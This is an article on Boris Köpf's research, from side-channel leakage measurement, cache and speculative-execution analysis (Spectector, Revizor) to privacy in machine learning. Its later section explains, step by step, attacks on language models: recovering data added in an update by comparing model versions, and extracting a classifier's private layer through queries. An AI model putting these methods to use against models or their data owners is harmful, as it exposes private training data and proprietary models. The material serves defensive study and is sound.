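# Boris Köpf's career at ETH Zurich, IMDEA Software and Microsoft

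## Mathematics, the ETH Zurich doctorate and the Max Planck years, to 2010

Boris Köpf is a computer security researcher who studies how to measure and limit what computer systems reveal about secret data. According to his home page, he earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich, then worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany and the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid before joining Microsoft in November 2018.

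### Education and first posts

Köpf trained as a mathematician. A short biography from the IMDEA Software Institute, *Boris Köpf*, lists studies at the Universidad de Chile, in Campinas in Brazil and at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he took a master's degree. The biography calls the Brazilian university the "Universidade Federal de Campinas", probably a mistake for the state university, the Universidade Estadual de Campinas. According to Köpf's publication list, his 2002 Konstanz thesis was on algorithms for planar graphs (networks that can be drawn without crossing lines). Two papers from 2001, both co-written with Ulrik Brandes, dealt with drawing graphs and with software for social network analysis.

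Köpf began working on security when he moved to ETH Zurich and joined the Information Security group. In 2004 and 2005 he and Heiko Mantel published methods for automatically rewriting insecure programs so that they no longer leak information. From 2006 his main co-author was David Basin, of the same group. He finished his doctorate in 2007 with the thesis *Formal approaches to countering side-channel attacks*.

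He then went to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems as a postdoctoral researcher. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists him in the group of Michael Backes, a cryptographer who also held a chair at Saarland University. He stayed until he joined IMDEA in September 2010.

### Information flow, labels and side channels

Information flow is the way data entering a system influences its output or what an observer can see. Researchers who study it usually begin by labeling data according to how secret it is (confidentiality) or how far it should be trusted (integrity). The simplest scheme for confidentiality has two labels, high for secrets and low for what everyone may see. The classic security requirement, noninterference, is that changing the high inputs never changes anything a low observer can see.

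A decryption chip can fail this requirement even if its official output reveals nothing about the key. If it runs longer with some keys than with others, anyone who can time it precisely learns something about the key. The running time is then a side channel, an unintended source of information about a secret. Attackers have also recovered keys from power consumption and electromagnetic radiation.

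Noninterference is a yes-or-no test, and most useful systems fail it. Bultan (2021) uses the example of a password checker in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, a university lecture on Köpf and Basin's work. The checker has to tell the user whether a guess was right, so even a wrong guess rules out one password. With a million equally likely passwords, one such leak matters little, yet the checker fails the test just as a program that prints the password on the screen would. But an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually find the password, so the risk depends on how much each guess leaks and how many guesses the attacker gets.

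In 2006, Köpf and Basin took a first step beyond the yes-or-no test in *Timing-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis for Synchronous Systems*. They modeled a hardware circuit as a machine that makes one transition per clock tick, so that a difference in timing counts as a difference in behavior. The analyst can choose which secrets must produce the same behavior. Requiring this of all secrets gives ordinary noninterference. A weaker requirement is that secrets with the same number of 1-bits (the same Hamming weight) produce the same behavior, which allows the circuit to reveal that number but nothing more about a single input.

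To check a circuit, Köpf and Basin combined two copies of it in a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach. They gave the copies inputs that the circuit was supposed to treat alike and looked for a state in which an observer could tell the outputs apart. They found subtle timing leaks in a textbook circuit for finite-field exponentiation, an operation used in ElGamal decryption.

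But small permitted leaks can add up. Köpf and Basin give the example of a machine that takes in one secret bit per tick and reveals only its Hamming weight. The Hamming weight of a single bit is the bit itself, so over a long run the machine reveals the entire secret.

### The Köpf-Basin model of 2007

The best-known work of Köpf's ETH years deals with how this information builds up over repeated measurements. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) expresses an attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of measurements. Remaining uncertainty is the average number of bits of the secret that the attacker still lacks after those measurements.

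The model has a finite set of keys K, a set of messages M, and a function f. For a key k and a message m, f(k, m) is what the attacker observes, for instance the number of clock ticks a decryption takes. The key stays the same throughout. The model deliberately gives the attacker complete knowledge of the implementation and unlimited computing power, so that a bound that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones.

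The attacker sends a message and records the observation. Each message splits the keys into groups whose members would all produce the same observation, so the result shows which group holds the real key and rules out the rest. The attacker then picks the message that will best split the remaining keys and measures again. The attack is adaptive because each choice depends on the earlier results. Köpf and Basin represent the whole plan as a tree, with the full set of keys at the root and smaller and smaller sets further down.

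A small case shows what adaptivity is worth. Take four keys, 1 to 4, and three possible messages:

- message A separates {1} from {2, 3, 4}
- message B separates {1, 2} from {3, 4}
- message C separates {1, 2, 3} from {4}

An adaptive attacker can always identify the key with two measurements. The attacker starts with message B, which narrows the key to {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and then uses message A to distinguish 1 from 2 or message C to distinguish 3 from 4. An attacker who has to choose two different messages in advance cannot always identify the key, because every pair leaves two of the four keys indistinguishable.

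It remains to put a number on the uncertainty. Suppose that all keys are equally likely. The key then lies in a group B with probability |B|/|K|, where the bars stand for the number of keys in a set, and singling out one key among |B| takes log₂ |B| bits. Averaging over the groups gives

remaining uncertainty = (1/|K|) × Σ |B| log₂ |B|

with the sum running over all groups B. With 8 keys the attacker starts out lacking 3 bits. Suppose a measurement splits the keys into groups of 4, 2 and 2. The sum is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 12, and dividing by 8 leaves 1.5 bits. The measurement has given away half of the secret.

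The resistance of a system after n measurements, written Φ(n), is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible attack of that length. In the four-key case, Φ starts at 2 bits and drops to 1 after one measurement and 0 after two. Köpf and Basin proved that Φ never rises as n grows. They also allow measures other than bits, such as guessing entropy, the average number of guesses of the form "is it this key?" that the attacker still needs. In the 8-key example, it falls from 4.5 guesses to 2.

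### What the analyses found, and their limits

Köpf and Basin gave examples for both timing and power attacks. For the timing analysis, they simulated arithmetic circuits with operands of 2 to 8 bits and tabulated the clock ticks for every pair of key and message.

The circuit for integer multiplication does extra work only where the key has a 1-bit, so its running time reveals only the key's Hamming weight. By the formula above, about 5.5 bits of uncertainty about an 8-bit key remain, however many measurements the attacker takes. The circuit for exponentiation in a finite field leaked much more. One timing measurement revealed more than the Hamming weight, and a second could reveal the rest of the key. Measuring the leakage was far more useful than showing only that it existed, because both circuits leak.

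The most obvious limit is computing time. Finding the best attack by brute force takes time that grows with |M| raised to the power rⁿ, where r is the largest number of groups that a message can produce. With 256 messages, only two groups per message and three measurements, that factor is already 256⁸, about 18 billion billion. Köpf and Basin therefore used a greedy approximation, in which the attacker always picks the message that looks best for the next step alone. It is much faster, but it can miss the best attack and so make a system look somewhat safer than it is. Even the greedy method has to go through all the keys, and real keys are far longer than 8 bits. For larger operands, Köpf and Basin extrapolated, assuming that a circuit built to the same plan behaves the same way at any width, which is plausible for regular arithmetic circuits but hard to justify for much else.

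The results are also only as accurate as the hardware model. In a talk abstract from his time as a doctoral candidate, Köpf said he had tailored the approach to synchronous hardware, meaning circuits driven by a common clock, because faithful models of such circuits exist. He and Basin had judged in 2006 that precise timing models of general-purpose processors seemed out of reach.

Averaging can also hide a weak key. If one measurement singles out one key among 1,024 and leaves the other 1,023 looking alike, the average remaining uncertainty is 9.99 of 10 bits, which looks excellent, but whoever holds the exposed key has no protection left. Köpf and Basin were aware of this and defined a worst-case version of the measure, which counts the guesses needed for the keys that are easiest to find. The worst-case figure is the right one to use if a single broken key would be a disaster. The average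 better distinguishes two designs whose weakest keys are equally weak.

### Attackers who cannot see the message

In the 2007 model, the attacker chooses the messages. Message blinding, a common defense against timing attacks, removes that choice. The system multiplies the message by a random factor before decrypting it, then removes the factor's effect from the result. The attacker can still time the decryption but no longer knows which number the system is decrypting.

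At the Max Planck Institute, Backes and Köpf worked out how much an attacker can learn about a key by timing a system without knowing the messages it processes (*Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, 2008). A long series of timings shows how often each running time occurs, so two keys remain indistinguishable only if they produce every running time equally often. The formula for remaining uncertainty still applies, with keys grouped by their distribution of running times. This directly gives the limit for an unlimited number of measurements. Computing the value for a finite number n takes time exponential in n, and Backes and Köpf plotted only one, two and three measurements alongside the limit.

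They applied this to the same exponentiation circuit. The first timing revealed almost half of the information about the key, and later timings revealed the rest much more slowly. In the limit, the timings revealed the whole key, so blinding only slowed the leak. Backes and Köpf described their work as the first formal analysis, to their knowledge, of a countermeasure against timing attacks.

The finding refutes the idea that blinding by itself closes the timing channel. However, it concerns one circuit at small operand sizes, and it counts information without considering the computing power needed to derive a key from it. It does not show that blinding is useless in practice, since a system that changes its keys often enough may never give an attacker the measurements required.

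Blinding can protect part of a key however many observations an attacker makes. Backes and Köpf give an example with four keys and two messages, where one message separates {1, 2} from {3, 4} and the other separates {2, 3} from {1, 4}. An attacker who chooses the messages finds any key in two steps. If the attacker cannot see the messages and both are equally likely, keys 1 and 3 can never be told apart, because each key produces either observation half of the time, and half a bit of uncertainty always remains. For an attacker who sees the messages without choosing them, the uncertainty shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, since the same message might come up every time.

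The extended version by Backes and Köpf adds power analysis, with a hardware implementation of the AES cipher's substitution table as a proof of concept. They were noticeably more cautious about power than about timing. A count of clock ticks is a reasonable stand-in for time, but models of power consumption leave out some electrical effects and record the current only at chosen moments, so the bound does not cover an attacker who exploits what the model omits.

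### From circuits to programs

All of this work started from a complete table of observations for every key and message, which rules out programs with large inputs. In 2009 Backes, Köpf and Andrey Rybalchenko presented a method that avoids the table in *Automatic Discovery and Quantification of Information Leaks*. A model checker first analyzes the program and produces a logical description of each group of secret inputs that an observer cannot tell apart. The method then counts the inputs in each group and uses the group sizes in the same kind of formula as before. The description of a group can be short even if the group is enormous, so the method need not run the program on every input. It still requires that the model checker can handle the program and that the groups are simple enough to count.

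In 2009, Köpf and Markus Dürmuth developed a countermeasure against timing attacks, with a security proof. In 2010, he continued the themes above in a paper with Geoffrey Smith on how well blinded cryptography withstands timing attacks and another with Rybalchenko on approximate and randomized methods for measuring leaks. Köpf and Basin (2011) published a journal version of the 2007 model and used it to measure what a security protocol leaks, which suggests that the approach is not confined to side channels.

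Nobody yet had information-theoretic bounds for systems with caches, the small fast memories that processors use to avoid waiting for main memory. Backes and Köpf had pointed out this gap in 2008.

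## Leaks in processors: Madrid from 2010 and Microsoft from 2018

Köpf joined IMDEA as an assistant research professor in September 2010, according to the IMDEA Software Institute's notice *Boris Köpf joins the Institute* (2010). A profile for PLDI 2018, a programming languages conference, lists him as an associate research professor. According to his home page, he had tenure at IMDEA before he moved to Microsoft in November 2018.

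Köpf continued his research on processors and several collaborations after moving from Madrid to Microsoft. He worked on measuring cache leaks with Goran Doychev, his doctoral student in Madrid. With Jan Reineke of Saarland University, he worked first on caches and later on speculative execution. Marco Guarnieri of IMDEA was the lead author of the work on speculative execution, and Pepe Vila, also of IMDEA, joined them for the work on leakage contracts. Köpf also worked with Oleksii Oleksenko on testing commercial processors and with Stavros Volos of Microsoft on isolating cloud customers from one another.

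### CacheAudit

A cache stores recently used memory in blocks called lines, often 64 bytes long. Cached data loads faster, so an attacker who shares a cache with another program can use timing to work out which lines that program has used. If a cipher looks up a table entry that depends on the key, the line containing that entry reveals something about the key.

In *CacheAudit* (2013), Doychev, Feld, Köpf, Reineke and Laurent Mauborgne presented a tool that puts an upper limit on such leaks. The tool takes a compiled program and a description of the cache as input. It needs the compiled version because the compiler decides where code and data sit in memory.

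CacheAudit does not run the program on every possible key. It works with sets of values that are certain to include all the real ones, and so covers every execution at once. The result is a set of possible observations that may be too large but never leaves one out. The tool then counts them:

leak in bits ≤ log₂ (number of possible observations)

Four possible observations can divide the keys into at most four groups, so they reveal at most 2 bits. If only one observation is possible, the limit is 0 bits, which proves that this attacker learns nothing. A limit above zero does not prove a leak, because some of the counted observations may never occur. The tool handles attackers who see the cache state, the sequence of hits and misses, or the total running time.

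Doychev and colleagues applied CacheAudit to encryption and sorting programs and obtained the first formal proofs of security for implementations that load their tables into the cache in advance or access memory in a pattern independent of the data. Mantel, Weber and Köpf (2017) later extended the tool to compare several AES implementations. For those that use lookup tables, the limit on leakage stopped changing once the cache was large enough to give each of the cipher's memory blocks its own place.

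### What the compiler can undo

In *Rigorous Analysis of Software Countermeasures against Cache Attacks*, Doychev and Köpf (2016) extended CacheAudit and applied it to ElGamal decryption with 3,072-bit keys. They compared six ways of raising a number to a secret power, the central step in decryption, using code from the widely used libraries libgcrypt and OpenSSL.

The simplest method goes through the secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. For libgcrypt 1.5.2, the analysis gave a leak of 1 bit per round, the entire secret bit. Version 1.5.3 always multiplies and then decides whether to keep the result, which closed the leak through the data cache. But the decision still needs a small branch in the code, and that branch can show up in the instruction cache.

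Whether the program leaks the secret bit depends on the compiler. With the usual optimization setting, the program loads the same cache lines whichever way the branch goes, so an attacker who sees only the order in which new lines appear learns nothing from the branch. With optimization turned off and 32-byte lines, the program loads one of the lines only for one value of the bit, so the attacker can learn the bit. A programmer cannot see this difference in the source code. Even with optimization, the result covers only the branch, and memory accesses in the next round might still reveal the bit.

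Faster methods process several bits at a time and look up precomputed numbers in a table. Doychev and Köpf calculated these limits for leaks through the data cache:

| Table lookup | Attacker sees cache lines | Attacker sees exact addresses |
|---|---|---|
| libgcrypt 1.6.1, no protection | 2.3 bits | 5.6 bits |
| libgcrypt 1.6.3, reads every entry | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| OpenSSL 1.0.2f, interleaves the entries | 0 bits | 1,152 bits |
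| OpenSSL 1.0.2g, interleaves and reads every entry | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The figure of 1,152 bits is far too high. The table has eight entries, so learning which one the program used reveals only 3 bits. But the program fetches the entry in 384 separate reads, and the analysis counted 3 bits for each because it could not detect that all the reads depend on the same choice. The leak itself is real, and an attack called CacheBleed had already exploited it by observing accesses to parts of a cache line. OpenSSL's developers released version 1.0.2g in response.

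The proofs cover only the parts of the programs that earlier attacks had targeted, and CacheAudit could not handle many ordinary programs. *Identifying Cache-Based Side Channels through Secret-Augmented Abstract Interpretation* (2019), which presents a competing tool, reports that CacheAudit failed on all of the paper's test cases. Some contained instructions that CacheAudit did not support, and it also rejected indirect function calls, where the program chooses which function to call as it runs.

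Köpf supervised Doychev's doctoral thesis, *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks* (2016), which treats the choice of a defense against timing attacks as a game between a defender and an attacker. In some cases, the best choice was a defense that leaked a little, because it ran faster than a leak-free program without making the system less secure.

### Spectre and Spectector

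These analyses considered only the instructions that a program is supposed to execute. Doychev and Köpf had said they made no claims about advanced processor features such as out-of-order execution. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit instructions the processor executes speculatively, which these analyses had left out.

Spectre exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether the program needs them. A program may check that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. If the check has to wait for slow main memory, the processor predicts the result and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it undoes the changes to its registers and main memory, but not all the changes to the cache. By then it may have read secret data outside the array and used that data to choose another address to read,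 which leaves a trace in the cache. The program's check is correct, so an analysis that follows only the intended path misses the leak.

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, gave a definition of security against this kind of leak and a tool to check it. Reineke, José Morales and Andrés Sánchez were the other authors. They assume an attacker who sees the addresses of all memory accesses and the path taken through the program. Call the list of these observations normal(s) when the program starts in state s and runs without speculation, and speculative(s) when it runs with speculation. The program is secure if, for any two starting states s and t,

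normal(s) = normal(t) implies speculative(s) = speculative(t)

In the array example, two starting states can share a position that fails the check and differ only in the secret data outside the array. Without speculation, the program skips the read, so the observations are the same. With speculation, the second address depends on the secret, so the observations differ and the program fails the test.

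The definition covers only the leaks that speculation adds. A program that leaks its key through ordinary memory accesses can still pass, because its observations already differ between keys without speculation. Ordinary leaks therefore need a separate check.

Manufacturers do not fully disclose how their processors predict branches, so Spectector assumes that every prediction is wrong and that the processor follows the wrong path for a limited number of steps. Guarnieri and colleagues showed that a program secure under this assumption is also secure for a large class of real predictors. The tool represents all paths through a program as formulas and uses a solver to look for two starting states that violate the definition.

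They tested Spectector on 15 vulnerable examples by the cryptographer Paul Kocher, compiled into 240 small programs with three major compilers and various settings. It found all the leaks Kocher had pointed out, as well as subtle ones that tools searching for known patterns cannot find. It also found places where compilers had added unnecessary protection that slowed the program down. The original tool covered only mispredicted branches, one of several kinds of speculation.

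### Leakage contracts

Spectector checks a program against one fixed model of how a processor behaves. But processors differ, and designers were proposing many hardware defenses against Spectre. Programmers needed to know what each defense guaranteed and what they still had to do themselves.

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) proposed leakage contracts in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*. A leakage contract is a formal statement of what a processor may reveal about a program's data. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program, any two starting states that give the same observations under the contract also look the same to an attacker observing the real hardware. The programmer must ensure that secrets never affect the observations that the contract allows.

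Guarnieri and colleagues built their contracts from two choices. The first is whether an attacker may see only the addresses of memory accesses and the path through the program, or also the values loaded from memory. The second is whether the attacker may see this only for instructions the program needs, or also for instructions on mispredicted paths. A contract that allows more observations is easier for a hardware designer to satisfy but leaves more work for the programmer. At one extreme, the processor reveals nothing and can safely run any program.

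They then modeled several proposed defenses on a simple processor and proved which contracts each one satisfies. Defenses that delay speculative reads, or delay operations that depend on speculatively read data, work well for sandboxing, which keeps an untrusted program, such as code from a web page, inside its own area of memory. With these defenses, ordinary bounds checks are enough for sandboxing.

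The same "secure speculation" hardware defenses do not fully protect cryptographic code. Such code has to read its key to do its work, and a mispredicted branch can then leak a value that the program was allowed to read. Even code that follows the traditional rules against timing leaks therefore needs further checks or special instructions that stop speculation.

Other researchers adopted the idea. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024), a paper on checking processor designs, credits Guarnieri and colleagues with the first set of formalized contracts. The original proofs concerned a small model processor with a simplified instruction set, so they could not show whether a processor on sale satisfied any of the contracts.

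### Revizor

Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, found a way to test this without knowing how the processor works inside. The other authors were Köpf, by then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, and Mark Silberstein of the Technion in Israel. Their tool searches for cases in which a processor reveals more than a contract allows:

1. Revizor generates a short random program, at first with about eight instructions. It leaves out loops and confines memory accesses to a small area.
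2. It generates random inputs for the program, at first 50. It deliberately limits their variety so that some of them will look alike under the contract.
3. It runs the program on each input in an emulator, a software imitation of the processor, which records what the contract allows an attacker to see. If the contract allows leaks from mispredicted branches, the emulator follows those branches too. Revizor then groups the inputs that give the same record.
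4. It runs the program on the real processor with the same inputs and measures which parts of the cache the program has used. It repeats each measurement to reduce noise.
5. It compares the measurements within each group. If two inputs in a group leave different traces, it swaps their places in the test sequence to check that earlier runs did not cause the difference. If the difference persists, it reports a violation.

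When a round of tests finds nothing and has stopped producing new combinations of instructions, Revizor moves on to longer programs and more inputs.

A program might read from one array at position x and then, only if y is less than 10, from a second array at position y. Two inputs both set x to 10, but one sets y to 20 and the other sets it to 30. The program should skip the second read both times, so a contract that covers only normal execution treats the inputs as equal. If the processor mispredicts the branch, it reads a different address for each input, and Revizor reports a violation. Under a contract that allows leaks from mispredicted branches, the contract's records for the two inputs differ, so the same behavior is not a violation. Researchers can therefore permit the leaks they know about and search for others.

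Oleksenko and colleagues tested two generations of Intel processors, Skylake and Coffee Lake. On average, Revizor took about 5 minutes to find the branch-prediction form of Spectre and 73 minutes to find another form, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished. It also rediscovered MDS, a leak from the processor's internal buffers, on Skylake. On Coffee Lake, which has a hardware fix for MDS, it found a related flaw, LVI. MDS and LVI each took less than 8 minutes to find. Random search works this quickly because many programs expose the same flaw, and the tool needs to find only one.

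One new finding was that the time a division takes, which depends on the numbers involved, can determine whether a speculative read happens early enough to leave a trace in the cache. An attacker could thus learn about the numbers from the cache without timing the division. Existing defenses blocked this variant, so the researchers did not report it to Intel. They also found that Coffee Lake can change its cache for a write that it later cancels. Two published defense proposals had assumed that this does not happen.

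Oleksenko and colleagues caution that a test that finds no violation does not prove that a processor is free of leaks. In one of their experiments, Revizor searched for 24 hours without finding a violation. When an anonymous reviewer repeated the experiment, the tool found a new variant of the second form of Spectre, which Intel's existing patch stops. Revizor also looked at only one kind of cache and discarded traces that appeared only once, so it could overlook rare leaks or leaks through other parts of the processor.

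Köpf's home page lists two related papers from 2023. One is about finding speculative leaks more efficiently by random testing, and the other is about leaks that occur when an instruction causes an exception, for example by trying to read forbidden memory.

### Isolation in the cloud and later work

Cloud providers run virtual machines for different customers on the same processor. The machines have separate memory, but they may share caches and other hardware through which information can leak.

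*Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (2024) describes Marghera, a system that divides up this shared hardware. Marghera uses "isolation contracts", which state how to split a particular processor's threads and memory among virtual machines so that no information leaks through shared parts. Köpf wrote the paper with Volos, Fournet, Oleksenko and Jana Hofmann, and it won a Distinguished Paper Award at the ACM CCS security conference.

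The method relies on memory coloring. The address of a piece of data determines where in a cache the processor stores it, so the software that manages the virtual machines can give each machine only addresses that lead to its own part of the cache. But the address also determines which part of several other resources the processor uses, including the banks of main memory, and one division of addresses has to work for all of them. Volos and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the previously unknown rules that link addresses to resources on their test processor, the AMD EPYC 7543P.

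*Preventing side-channels in the cloud* (2024), a Microsoft Research post by Volos and Köpf, describes a prototype based on Microsoft's Hyper-V software. They reported that the prototype closed all the side channels they had identified and slowed programs only slightly. They acknowledged that reverse engineering one processor gives an incomplete picture and is not practical for all the different processors in a cloud. Microsoft was working with manufacturers on isolation schemes for future processors.

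The original Revizor ran each test program in a single setting, so it could not test whether existing protections stop information from crossing from one virtual machine to another or from the operating system to an ordinary program. Oleksenko, Solt, Fournet, Hofmann, Köpf and Volos (2025) extended it to do this in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*. The new version generates code for several isolated programs, switches between them and checks whether data from one leaks to another. Switching makes measurements less predictable, so the tool compares statistical distributions of many measurements.

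The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days. They found four new leaks:

- One exposed data in the cache from one virtual machine to another.
- One exposed values that the core of the operating system had recently stored to an ordinary program.
- Two showed that AMD processors speculatively execute certain privileged instructions in ordinary programs, which should not be able to use them.

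The campaign produced only two false alarms. The researchers informed the manufacturers in June 2024, and AMD issued four entries in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities, along with guidance on fixes. The results are strong evidence that existing isolation had gaps on processors already in use, although random testing cannot rule out others.

Work on checking programs has also continued. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) extends the Spectector method to combinations of different kinds of speculation. It combines a separate model of each kind, so it can find leaks that appear only when the kinds interact. If the analysis finds no leak, the program is secure against the kinds of speculation in the model. Hardware tests such as Revizor are needed to check whether a real processor does anything the model leaves out.

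## Privacy in machine learning and language models, 2019 to 2024

At Microsoft, Köpf also began to study what machine learning models reveal. In this work the secret is the model itself or its training data, and the attacker usually sees only the model's answers. A designer can sometimes remove a timing leak without changing what a program does, but a model has to give answers to be useful, so the practical question is how much those answers reveal.

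Köpf worked on privacy in machine learning with a stable group of Microsoft colleagues. Santiago Zanella-Béguelin, Shruti Tople and Andrew Paverd co-wrote all six papers described below, while Lukas Wutschitz co-wrote four and Ahmed Salem three.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

Companies often retrain language models, for example to teach a phone keyboard new words, adapt a public model to a firm's own email, or remove a user's personal data on request. In each case, someone may be able to query both the old and new versions. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues studied what that person can learn about the data that changed.

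A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The attack compares these probabilities in the two versions:

differential score of a phrase = Σ (new probability of each token − old probability of that token)

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. A five-token phrase can score at most 5, and a high score suggests that the phrase, or a similar one, was in the added data. There are too many phrases to try them all, so the attack builds them one token at a time, keeping only the beginnings that score best.

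To test this, the researchers planted invented five-word phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in three collections of text with 900,000 to 103 million tokens. The attack recovered the planted phrase in most settings. Phrases made of rare words were the easiest to find. In one model of Reddit comments, such a phrase scored 2.83 even though it made up only one token in a million.

They also tested the attack on real text, training one model on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", the attack returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second most likely result. The phrase occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the second model did not find it among the top 10,000 results.

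If a company deletes someone's data to comply with privacy law and retrains its model, anyone who still has the old version can compare the two and look for the data the company removed.

Mixing the private data with harmless data was not a reliable defense. When the researchers retrained a model from scratch, the score of one planted phrase stayed at about 3.03, whether the added data was a fifth the size of the original data or the same size. Training further on public data after the private update worked better in one test, cutting the score from 3.27 to 0.26. Differential privacy, explained below, also reduced the leak, but it made training slower and the models less useful.

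The models were small recurrent networks and a four-layer Transformer, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. But the method does not depend on model size. Anyone who can get next-token probabilities from a public model and a privately adapted version of it can still make the comparison.

### Copying part of a model

In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) treated the model as the secret that an attacker tries to learn. Many text classifiers have two parts. A public encoder, such as Google's BERT, turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small private layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible answer, for example "positive" or "negative". The attacker can run the encoder on their own computer but can only query the complete classifier.

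The private layer is a linear function, f(x) = Ax + b. If x were a single number, this would be a straight line, and two points would determine it. BERT-base produces 768 numbers, so 769 suitable queries are enough in theory. The attacker sends texts to the classifier, computes the encoder's numbers for the same texts and solves for A and b. If the service returns probabilities rather than raw scores, the attacker cannot recover A and b exactly but can still find values that give the same answers.

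When the owner had left the encoder unchanged, 1,536 queries were enough to make a copy that matched the original on every test input. The queries could be ordinary texts of the kind the service was built for, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from normal use.

The attack worked less well when the owner trained the encoder along with the private layer, because the public encoder's output then only approximated that of the owner's encoder. In a test on classifying opinions, the attack needed 1,821 queries while the best earlier method needed 67,349, but the attack's copies agreed with the original 10% less. The attack performed poorly on the harder task of judging how two sentences relate. Combining the two methods gave slightly better copies than the earlier method alone, without extra queries.

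A later attack did not need a public encoder. *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) describes how it used ordinary paid access to recover the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack recovers only that layer, up to certain symmetries.

### Privacy threats as games

By 2022, researchers had described many attacks on training data, often with slightly different assumptions about the attacker. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022; "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge") describes these attacks in a common form borrowed from cryptography. Each threat becomes a game in which a challenger sets up a secret and an attacker tries to guess it.

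Their running example is a game that other researchers had introduced for membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data:

1. The challenger draws n training records at random from some population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks one of the training records. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the population.
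4. The challenger trains a model on the n training records.
5. The attacker receives the model, the chosen record, the training method, the number n and a description of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the attacker's success is measured by the advantage:

advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

An attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

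Small changes to the rules can make a result meaningless. Suppose half of the population is identical records, and on tails the challenger may pick only records that are not in the training data. The common record is almost certain to be in the training data, so the challenger will almost never pick it on tails. An attacker can then guess "heads" whenever that record appears and get an advantage of nearly 0.5 without looking at the model.

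Salem and colleagues also worked out when protection against one threat guarantees protection against another. One proof uses a game in which a much stronger attacker chooses every training record except the last, proposes two candidates for that one, and has to tell which the challenger used. This attacker can recreate the membership game by choosing all these records at random, and then run any membership attack with the same advantage. A model that resists the stronger attacker therefore also resists membership inference.

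The membership game measures the average risk over random records, so it can miss an unusual record that is easy to identify, much as the average in Köpf and Basin's 2007 model could hide a weak key. An attacker may still be able to reconstruct a record from a model that resists membership inference, because the reconstruction game gives the attacker all the other training records. None of the protections for individual records stops an attacker from learning about the training population as a whole, such as the share of women in it.

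The games describe steps in sequence, so they are a poor fit for federated learning, in which many parties train a model at the same time.

### Differential privacy and how to measure it

The stronger game corresponds to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. A training method T satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

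Pr[T(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(x′) ∈ O] + δ

If δ is 0 and ε is 0.69, replacing one record can at most double the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy. The parameter δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. The usual way to train a model with this protection is DP-SGD, which limits how much each record can influence a training step and then adds random noise.

The guarantee of differential privacy is often hard to interpret. Practitioners commonly use an ε of about 4. According to a formula that Salem and colleagues cite, this rules out only membership attacks that are right more than about 98% of the time. Real attacks on such models are usually far less accurate, because the guarantee also covers attackers who can watch and tamper with every step of training.

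Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, estimated the privacy that a training method provides against a particular attack. The tester trains many models, runs a membership attack on each and counts the two kinds of error. A false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR) together show that ε must be at least

max { ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

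If the attack is wrong in 25 of 100 cases of one kind and 35 of 100 of the other, the estimate of ε is about 0.96, but 200 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Earlier methods calculated a separate margin of error for each rate and then combined them, which made the range for ε wider than necessary. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues instead calculated how likely each pair of error rates is, given the results. In this example, their method narrowed the 90% range for ε from 0.295–1.489 to 0.522–1.268. In a simulation, it needed just over 500 trials to reach a precision that had previously taken about 1,500.

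That saves a lot of computing, since each trial normally requires a newly trained model. The researchers also tested a shortcut that gets many trials out of one model. It gave similar estimates for models trained with differential privacy, as long as the researchers did not rely on a single model for the records most at risk. For models trained without differential privacy, it underestimated the leak.

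The choice of records matters just as much. For an image classifier with a guaranteed ε of 10, attacks on random images gave a range of 0.005 to 0.17, which looks very safe, but attacks on the most exposed images gave 0.15 to 6.4. Both ranges apply only to the attack used, and a better attack could reveal more. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) warns that assuming the attack used is the strongest one leads to overconfident estimates, and its method treats the attack's strength as another unknown.

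### A formula for the risk

Estimates like these require training models and attacking them. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) derived a formula that gives an upper limit on the risk before training starts. Their approach is close to Köpf's early work in that it treats training as a channel that takes in a secret, such as whether a record was in the data, and outputs everything the attacker can observe.

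For membership inference, the limit is approximately

largest advantage ≤ erf( p√T / (√2 σ) )

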